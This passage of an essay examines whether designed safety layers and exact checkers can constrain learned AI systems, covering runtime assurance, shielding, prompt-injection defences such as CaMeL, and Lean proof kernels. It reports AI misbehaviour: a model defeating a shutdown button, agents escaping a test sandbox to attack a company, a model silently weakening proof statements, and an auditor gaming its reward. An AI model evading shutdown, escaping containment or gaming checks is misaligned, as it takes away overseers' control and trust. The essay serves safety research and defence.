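They also argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can dispute a stated assumption, such as the robot's braking figure, but not one buried in training data. More boldly, they argue that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated takeover would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But a takeover plan has to work only once, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's picture might also be as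 unreadable as the rest of its network.

This objection is therefore strongest against guarantees about people, diseases and societies. It is weaker for locks, chips and vehicles, where engineers choose the design and can build in a margin for error.

### Proofs around a model that nobody can verify

The competition results support a third objection, that proofs about the behaviour of frontier models are far out of reach. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, which is why they want to replace the networks with code. They concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and that some researchers think this would be too late. AI has become much better at finding proofs since they wrote, but that doesn't supply a missing specification or world model. Whether AI can supply those too is a separate dispute.

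Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, which is to verify the model's output instead of its weights. Suppose a language model translates a program from C into Rust. The specification is that the two programs behave identically, and the world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs. If a verifier proves that the programs match, it doesn't matter how the language model works or whether it was trying to deceive anyone. The approach is of little help with requests for medical or political advice, because there is no exact specification to check the answer against.

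## Can a designed safety layer protect a learned system while it runs?

A verifier that compares two programs can run slowly because nobody has to use the new program until the check is finished, but a controller in a moving vehicle has to act immediately, and often nobody can say whether a given command is right. Engineers can still use such a controller if they add runtime assurance, an architecture in which a simple, thoroughly analysed safety layer can override a complex controller during operation.

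### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha summed up as using simplicity to control complexity. Sha introduces the idea with a sorting problem in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly, but cannot prove the same of a faster one. They can put the fast program inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. The wrapper then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, even if a person replaces it and sorts by hand.

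A command to an aircraft is harder to check than a sorted list. Simplex therefore replaces the question of whether the command is correct with an easier one. Let R be the set of states from which the simple, trusted controller can still bring the system to safety:

- If every state the command could lead to before the next check is in R, carry it out.
- Otherwise, hand control to the trusted controller.

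The delivery robot needs about 1.4 metres to stop from its top speed of 1.5 metres per second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.15 metres between checks, so the switch must act while a wall is still about 1.6 metres away. A monitor set to trigger at one metre would detect the danger correctly, but too late for the robot to stop before hitting the wall.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

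Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the safety layer, that the layer runs on time, and that it keeps working through every fault in their fault model. The first requirement is hard to meet when the complex part is a capable AI agent. In Palisade's robot dog trials, the model could defeat the shutdown button because it could access the relevant code.

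### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues construct the safety layer automatically from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of an agent that learns to run a hot-water tank on as little energy as possible. The tank must never run dry or reach 100 litres, and whenever the agent opens or closes the inlet valve, the valve must stay that way for three seconds. Two parts of the rule are:

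G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G means "always" and each X means "one second later". The designers also need a rough model of the tank. Here, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out.

A program then treats the problem as a game against the environment, which can produce the worst flows that the model allows. It finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of that set. In this example, the game has 602 states. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. When the tank runs low, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it means three seconds of draining at up to a litre per second. Between those levels, the agent can pursue its own goal.

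Designers can place a shield before the agent, where it lists the safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. A shield placed after the agent works even if the agent has already finished training. During training, designers can penalise the agent for choices the shield replaces or give it the reward that the replacement earns. An agent given that reward never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions and may keep choosing them indefinitely. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

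The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the tank. If a faulty pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can overfill the tank. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out that designers seldom know the system's dynamics. Their shield needs only a range for each transition probability, and it keeps the agent safe to a required probability even under the worst values in those ranges. Designers can estimate the ranges from samples, but the guarantee then depends partly on the data.

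### Control barrier functions

Listing states works for a tank with a valve, but a robot moves continuously. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a method for such systems. Designers choose a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in state x. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The controller must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

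where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a system that starts in the safe set and obeys this inequality never leaves it.

For a robot approaching a wall, let h be the distance *d* to the wall and let α(h) = 0.5h. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5d. The robot may travel at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, and at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. A robot that always drives at the limit halves its distance to the wall every 1.4 seconds and never reaches it.

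The safety layer makes the smallest change to the learned controller's command that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_learned‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

At 2 metres from the wall, a request for 0.8 metres per second goes through unchanged, while a request for 1.5 becomes 1.

If the distance sensor reads 2 metres too far, the layer permits a speed of 0.5(d + 2), which is still 1 metre per second when the robot hits the wall. Ames and colleagues note that the condition also drives a system back towards the safe set if noise or modelling errors push it out. That would help a car that has drifted over a lane marking, but it comes too late for a robot that has hit a wall. The designers could subtract 2 metres from every reading, which restores the guarantee as long as the error never exceeds 2 metres. The robot will then stop 4 metres short if the sensor reads 2 metres too near. *Robustness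 of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies the related problem of errors in the equations of motion.

The robot must also be able to brake hard enough to stay within the limit. Following the limit from 10 metres away would require braking at 2.5 metres per second every second, and the delivery robot can manage only 1. But its top speed is 1.5 metres per second, so the limit affects it only within 3 metres of the wall, where it needs to brake at no more than 0.75.

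### Evidence from aircraft

The US Air Force has used a safety layer of this general kind for more than a decade. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness or become disoriented and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It does so at the last instant, because the Air Force's Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The pilot can override it.

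Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who had passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths. Both organisations helped build it, and a count of saves leaves out how often it failed or intervened needlessly. The saves are still good evidence that a simple layer can rescue a system whose main controller, here a pilot, has stopped working. Preventing ground collisions suits this method unusually well because the ground stays where the map shows it and climbing is nearly always safe.

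The aviation industry has standardized this approach, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as a way to approve functions that manufacturers cannot certify by the usual methods. Its worked examples include ground collision avoidance and an autopilot based on machine learning.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a safety layer in which designers must provide an input validator, a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed for its job. Every condition in which the complex function operates needs a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid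 operation.

The standard also lets manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This partly answers Sutton's objection to building things in, because a better learned controller can replace the old one and the safety layer doesn't have to be equally sophisticated. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has proposed a "gatekeeper" around powerful AI that relies on a similar division of labour.

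### Separating instructions from data

An AI agent that reads email and makes payments has no recovery maneuver comparable to an aircraft pulling up. Switching the agent off will not unsend a message or return a payment, so a safety layer has to check each action before the agent takes it. Most work on such layers concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read.

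One option is to restrict the agent's tools with permission rules. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such rules held against adaptive attacks, while a learned filter that had stopped every fixed attack let 28% of the adaptive ones through. They also found that loosely specified tasks were the most vulnerable.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) restricts how information moves through the agent. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged language model writes a short program to carry out the user's request, without access to any untrusted text. A second, quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.

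Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in some messages and tell him about a meeting. The program reads the messages, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the note. An instruction hidden in the messages to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes anything. An attacker could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore also checks the labels against a set of policies before each tool call, and can refuse to send a message to an address from an untrusted source.

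These policies apply to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. Like shielding, the check uses temporal logic. For example, a company might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from its network, or require that every security ticket the agent opens is eventually closed. If some path through the program breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the program. The checker includes paths that a loop can never take, so it may reject a safe program.

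### Security gained and tasks lost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on 16 simulated banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. They ran each task three times per model, and counted only completed runs when measuring CaMeL's resistance to attack:

| System | Models | Tasks done without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 2 | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |
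| CaMeL, policies on | 2 | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, enforcement on | 3 | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |

Separating the two models stopped most attacks by itself. In about two thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needed a tool that the program had no reason to call for the user's task. The policies stopped the remaining attacks, but they also made nearly half the tasks fail. There were only 16 tasks, so the small differences between Randori and CaMeL without policies mean little.

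Randori does better because its planner can "endorse" an untrusted value, or approve it for a sensitive use. The planner must do this before the agent reads any untrusted text. When Garby and colleagues removed the option, task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

Garby and colleagues also found a leak in CaMeL's labelling. Suppose a program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable never changes, so CaMeL leaves it labelled as public even though its value reveals that the balance is not low. They designed a small programming language that rules out such leaks, and gave a computer-checked proof of this that covers the interpreter running the agent. The language models inside the agent remain unverified, but a program that endorses nothing cannot violate the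 policies, even if an attacker controls the model that wrote it.

Protection for single agents does not automatically extend to teams. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which one agent delegates work to others. An agent could copy untrusted text into its instructions to another agent, which would then treat the text as a trusted request. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. However, multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter and inherits the labelling flaw that Garby and colleagues found, so its implementation doesn't yet guarantee the protection it was designed to provide.

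On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for the strongest two. Agents failed mostly because they had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Stronger models probably plan better, so this designed layer may reduce success rates less as learning improves.

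Learned defences can also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. *Indirect Prompt Injections: Are Firewalls All You Need, or Stronger Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that a learned injection detector cut the share of tasks an agent completed under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%.

### Is the necessary information missing?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training is the wrong tool for making agents act safely. A threatening message is harmful because of what it contains, so a model can learn to recognise one. Deleting an account may be right or wrong depending on what the user authorised and on who really gave the instruction. If auth(a) is the authority that action *a* uses and A is the authority the user granted, the agent must satisfy

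auth(a) ⊆ A

Li and Zhao say that A is absent from the text the model reads, and conclude that developers cannot build safe action into its weights. They want a mechanism outside the model to compare each action with the grant.

The evidence comes from earlier studies. In one, a model trained to resist injections obeyed disguised requests, such as deleting an account for a supposed quality test, 78% of the time. Models trained this way also failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. In another study, models without this training limited themselves to the authority they needed in under 15% of requests. Powerful tools are often the easier choice because they need fewer details from the agent.

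The core of the argument is sound. Suppose two companies send an agent identically worded deletion requests, and only one has authorised the deletion. Any procedure that sees only the text must treat both requests alike, so it gets one of them wrong. But this limit applies equally to hand-written rules and neural networks, and it no longer applies to a network whose input includes the authorisation. CaMeL's interpreter has an advantage because it records where each value came from, and the signature check in ShutdownMod similarly supplied a fact that the wording of a request could not.

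The text also often contains useful clues. The original model in the deletion example refused the request that the specially trained one obeyed, so it had already learned something about suspicious instructions from training. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks on agents without CaMeL succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and never with GPT-5.5, though they warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. Even so, the results fit Li and Zhao's weaker claim, that safe action is hard to learn, better than their claim that developers cannot install it in the weights.

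A version of the set-up claim still holds: someone has to record the permission the user granted and make it available where the system decides. Keeping the comparison outside the model also helps with evidence, because engineers can inspect it and an attacker can't change its result through prompting.

Someone still has to work out what the agent is permitted to do. A user who asks an agent to clear out old email probably wants it to delete newsletters and keep tax receipts, but a permission system can apply this distinction only if someone has written it down. Inferring it from the request is a task for a language model, and Li and Zhao list specifying authority for open-ended tasks as an open problem. CaMeL and Randori likewise rely on a learned model to turn the request into a program. Garby and colleagues concede that nothing in their system stops an overly permissive planner from endorsing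 anything.

### Harms that look like permitted actions

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The agent used the right tool in the way the user had asked, and the only sign of the attack was the meaning of the text. A rule against making payments based on untrusted files would have stopped the attacks, but it would also have blocked the user's legitimate task. Garby and colleagues note that evaluations of similar systems found much the same kind of failure, which they regard as a limit of defences that track only where information comes from.

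Other harms take this form even without an attacker. An agent might write software with a subtle security flaw, leave an inconvenient result out of a report, or give a colleague misleading advice. Each action uses a permitted tool on permitted data. Designers cannot define the safe states, as they can for a tank or an aircraft, because nobody has exactly defined what makes a report misleading.

A learned monitor can at least attempt such judgements. Classifiers like Anthropic's already screen conversations for harmful content, and a similar system could compare an invoice with a company's usual suppliers. But a monitor that can assess invoices is too complex to verify in the way Sha intended, and an attacker can search for a false invoice that it accepts.

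The two kinds of layer can compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. If a fixed rule limits the agent to £100 of payments a day, a false invoice that fools the learned monitor costs at most £100 that day. The company can then correct the monitor before the losses mount, which makes the problem low-stakes in Christiano's sense. This works for money because it is easy to count, but nobody knows how to write a similar limit for misleading advice.

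## Will AI output always need a checker that was not learned?

A spending cap limits what a wrong answer can cost, but in some kinds of work a fixed program can reject wrong answers before anyone uses them. A learned system proposes answers, the program checks each one, and people keep only those that pass. Nobody has to trust the learned system, as in the translation from C into Rust.

A checker that was not learned works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Someone factoring 8,051 by dividing by each prime in turn won't find a factor until the 23rd prime, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second, but the search can take years of computing.

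Some claims have no such short check. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, contrast two kinds of statement, where R(w) is a test that a computer can always finish:

- ∃w R(w), or "some w passes". An example is "this theorem has a proof", where w is the proof.
- ∀w ¬R(w), or "no w passes". An example is "this program has no security hole", where w would be an attack.

One successful w proves that such a w exists, but no list of failed attacks proves that every attack will fail. Kang and Kim prove that a better proposer doesn't change this. If the system stops after a set number of candidates, every "yes" it returns is right, but on undecidable problems infinitely many of its "no" answers are wrong.

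Their example is an incident from July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained previously unknown vulnerabilities. A checker can establish that no attack exists only if somebody supplies a proof, which is a finite object it can check.

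### How Lean reduces trust to a kernel

Lean, a programming language, is the tool that mathematicians most often use to write proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. Suppose *a* proves A and *b* proves B. A proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is then a function that takes the pair (a, b) and returns (b, a). A small trusted program inside Lean, called the kernel, works out the function's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. Long proofs combine many such steps.

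The tools that search for a Lean proof can be arbitrarily complicated, because each must give the kernel a finished proof to check, written in a very simple language. A Lean proof is therefore as trustworthy as the kernel's code, according to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration. The same reasoning applies when a language model writes the proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

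The kernel is small compared with the proofs it checks. In Dvořák and van Doorn's *Trusted codebase size* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Floris van Doorn guesses that the official kernel has about 20,000 lines of code. Independent kernels that other people wrote to check the same proofs have about 6,000 to 8,000 lines.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. This function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code has 17 million lines in 175,187 files, about 850 times van Doorn's estimate of the kernel's length.

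Nobody could have read all that in a day. But the next day, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. They had confirmed four things:

1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted it: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.
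2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in different programming languages. They read an inert export, so malicious code in the proof files could not interfere.

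On the day of the release, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent kernel called nanoda had accepted the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also listed the axioms the theorem depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones. This rules out an obvious way to cheat, adding the hypothesis or something equivalent as an assumption.

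Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks and got the same result. Both mathematicians had Claude Code run the checks, so an Anthropic product was helping to check an Anthropic proof. This matters less because Rubinstein published the scripts and many other people reproduced the main steps.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also describes a much shorter version, which a team at Anthropic posted with Claude five days after the first. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true before they had a complete account of it that a person could read.

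### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement is the right one. Suppose the specification of a sorting program says only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof of that would pass any kernel. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items, as Sha's sorting wrapper did. Even this can go wrong, because if it means only that every item in one list appears somewhere in the other, the program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. A sound version counts the copies:

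- out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j
- count(x, out) = count(x, in) for every x

A program that meets both conditions could still take a thousand years to finish or send the list to a stranger, since neither condition covers running time or privacy.

Mathematicians face the same problem. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. The opposite mistake, a statement that is too weak, is more dangerous because Lean will accept a proof of it.

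OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had a short, carefully checked statement. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of that library's definitions of the exceptional groups.

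A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean file did not confirm the written argument.

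Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. But people who rely on an AI's plain-language explanation of a proof have to check the explanation separately.

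### Proofs about software

To verify a program, engineers usually feed the code and its specification to a tool that turns them into a list of statements to prove. Lean (2026) gives the example of Aeneas, which translates Rust programs so that people can prove things about them in Lean. Verified software has been rare because writing the proofs used to take experts years.

Language models can now do much of this work. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent that explores a software project, writes proofs and repairs the ones that fail. A proof counts only if Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, accepts it. The paper reports that simply connecting a general coding agent to Rocq was not enough, so the agent also gets detailed information about what remains to be proved.

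*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that a language model writing proofs about a compiler silently changed some of the statements to make them easier to prove. The kernel can't detect this, because an easier statement with a valid proof is still a theorem. The model also falsely assumed that certain variables could never have the same name, and this assumption was hidden in the last two steps it had left unproved. When the researchers pointed out the error, the model repaired the proof.

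Developers can prevent silent changes by keeping the specification in a file that the model cannot edit and automatically comparing the model's version with it, as volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis. But the original specification may itself be flawed. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five popular sets of Lean problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Automatic checks found 4,833 possible defects, 398 of them mechanically confirmed, including false statements and trivially true ones. Such defects can raise or lower reported success rates, since a model gets credit for trivial problems and can't solve impossible ones.

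### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, that had been written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), a week-old version of nanoda accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. De Moura's team fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a bug report.

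Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, that independent checkers add little. He knew of no case of one catching an error that a kernel had missed, and compares them to a spare car towed on a trailer, which also fails to start. De Moura's report, published two days later, partly answers this. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These bugs show that someone who wants to pass off a false proof usually has to defeat two different programs, but because people had gone looking for them, they don't show how often a second checker would catch a mistake that nobody was looking for.

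Errors can also arise outside the kernel. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a flaw in a function for cutting up strings of text that made Lean appear to accept an absurdly short proof of Fermat's theorem. The flaw affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version that Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. The result from nanoda, a separate program written in a different language, is therefore more valuable.

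A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024), an early effort to do this, exposed a bug that would have let Lean accept a false proof. In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would include con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a proof of a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent.

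The official kernel checked this proof, so a flaw in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program might also contain bugs. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas to prove that the new program, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to contain the same bug.

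AI can therefore already write and verify checkers. Con-leche is still designed rather than learned, because no later training can change what it accepts. Some people worry that AI agents might look for bugs in a kernel to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. If agents did start doing this, a fixed checker would still be sensible, because its developers can fix a bug once and recheck every earlier proof.

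### Tasks without an exact checker

The best argument against expecting this division to last is that most valuable work, such as medical or political advice, has no exact checker. Kang and Kim point out that no mathematical procedure can decide whether an estimated probability matches the true one, because the true probability depends on the world. Developers already use language models to judge work that can't be checked exactly.

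Learned judges are also useful in software. An automatic tool can detect a crash without knowing what the program is for, but such tools rarely detect logic bugs. A logic bug is behaviour that conflicts with the unwritten rules of how the software should work, such as a shop letting a customer use the same refund twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways to find these bugs with language models and reports that the simplest worked best. The model has to infer what the developers meant, which no fixed checker can do.

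But a capable proposer can exploit a learned judge's errors. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and its errors are independent, a system that submits 100 different bad answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Reward hacking makes this worse, as when Rosu and Wang's automated auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. A correct proof kernel rejects every invalid proof, so training against it rewards only valid ones. The system can still cheat by changing the statement it is supposed to prove, so developers have to protect that too.

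A learned judge can sometimes supply something that a fixed checker can confirm. *Mizzle* (2026) presents a logic in which language models write proofs that a program is wrong, and the proof assistant Rocq checks them. The method can certify bugs in unmodified OCaml 5 code, so developers don't have to rely on the model's judgment that a bug is real. This works because a single example can establish that a bug exists. The method does not help show that no bugs remain, and it requires a written rule for what counts as a bug, which logic bugs usually lack.

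For tasks with an exact specification, better AI makes a fixed checker more useful. In formal mathematics, the checker is the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks each proof. Its job has hardly changed, but people can use it for far more now that AI can write formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify a paper.

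### An instance of the bitter lesson?

Pairing a learned system with a fixed checker fits Sutton's lesson better than it might seem to. The Go program he describes could learn from self-play only because fixed rules decided who won each game. Lean's kernel serves much the same purpose in mathematics. It contains rules of inference but no proof strategies or theories of particular subjects, such as prime numbers. These rules do not prevent the system that searches for proofs from improving with more computation.

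The kernel needs engineering to keep up with growing libraries. De Moura says one project already has more than 50 million lines and people are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. Current methods for using independent checkers will not scale that far, so Lean's developers are working on ways to recheck only what has changed. These improvements can make checking faster without changing what counts as a proof.

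Sutton's argument is more of a threat to the human-written definitions and specifications around the kernel than to the kernel itself. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines, written by more than 700 contributors. Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library that defines the finite simple groups, is already longer and growing fast. If AI systems write most definitions as well as most proofs, the kernel will still be able to check whether each theorem follows from the definitions, but not whether a definition means what people think it means. Human readers or learned judges will have to check that.

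## Does the bitter lesson defeat guaranteed safe AI?

A definition in a mathematics library has to match an idea that mathematicians already share. Guaranteed safe AI, the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, also needs definitions of power grids, pathogens and harm. Sutton's history suggests that people who write out such things will lose to people who scale up learning. The objection runs as follows:

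1. A guarantee about an AI system's effects on the world needs an explicit model of the world and an explicit account of harm.
2. People have to build both by hand, and this kind of knowledge engineering lost in chess, speech and vision.
3. The approach will therefore work only in narrow fields, or arrive too late to control the most dangerous systems.

Most of the arguments here come from two critics, neither of whom relies on Sutton. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) accepts that AI will help with proofs, but argues that the bottleneck is modelling and specification. Human experts have put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain mapping without coming close to the models a guarantee would need. Dickson therefore doubts that even a vast number of AI systems at the level of human experts would change much, and thinks that superintelligent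 AI might, but that by then it would be too late.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

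Some evidence for the second step comes from researchers who favour explicit models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, notes that AI with a separate world model dominates in games and simulations, where people supply the model. It has generally done less well where it has to learn the model.

### Letting AI write the models

Nora Ammann, a co-author of Dalrymple's paper, answers the bitter lesson objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann reads Sutton as arguing against hard-coded heuristics and in favour of methods that scale, such as learning and search. An AI system that writes formal models uses both learning and search. It would draft parts of a world model, suggest changes, and look for counterexamples that might surprise the human experts. The experts would audit the model and the specification, and a proof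 checker would check the proofs.

Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a neural network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the learned method into Python code, and Tegmark's team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Nobody had to write the method by hand. But Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition has a very short specification and needs no model of the physical world.

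Ammann also argues that a world model can be rough if it errs on the safe side, as the delivery robot's does. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for example, it would be enough to check every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would not require simulating a human body. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 30,000 pairs to check. If each check had a one-in-a-million chance of missing a dangerous pair, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 3%.

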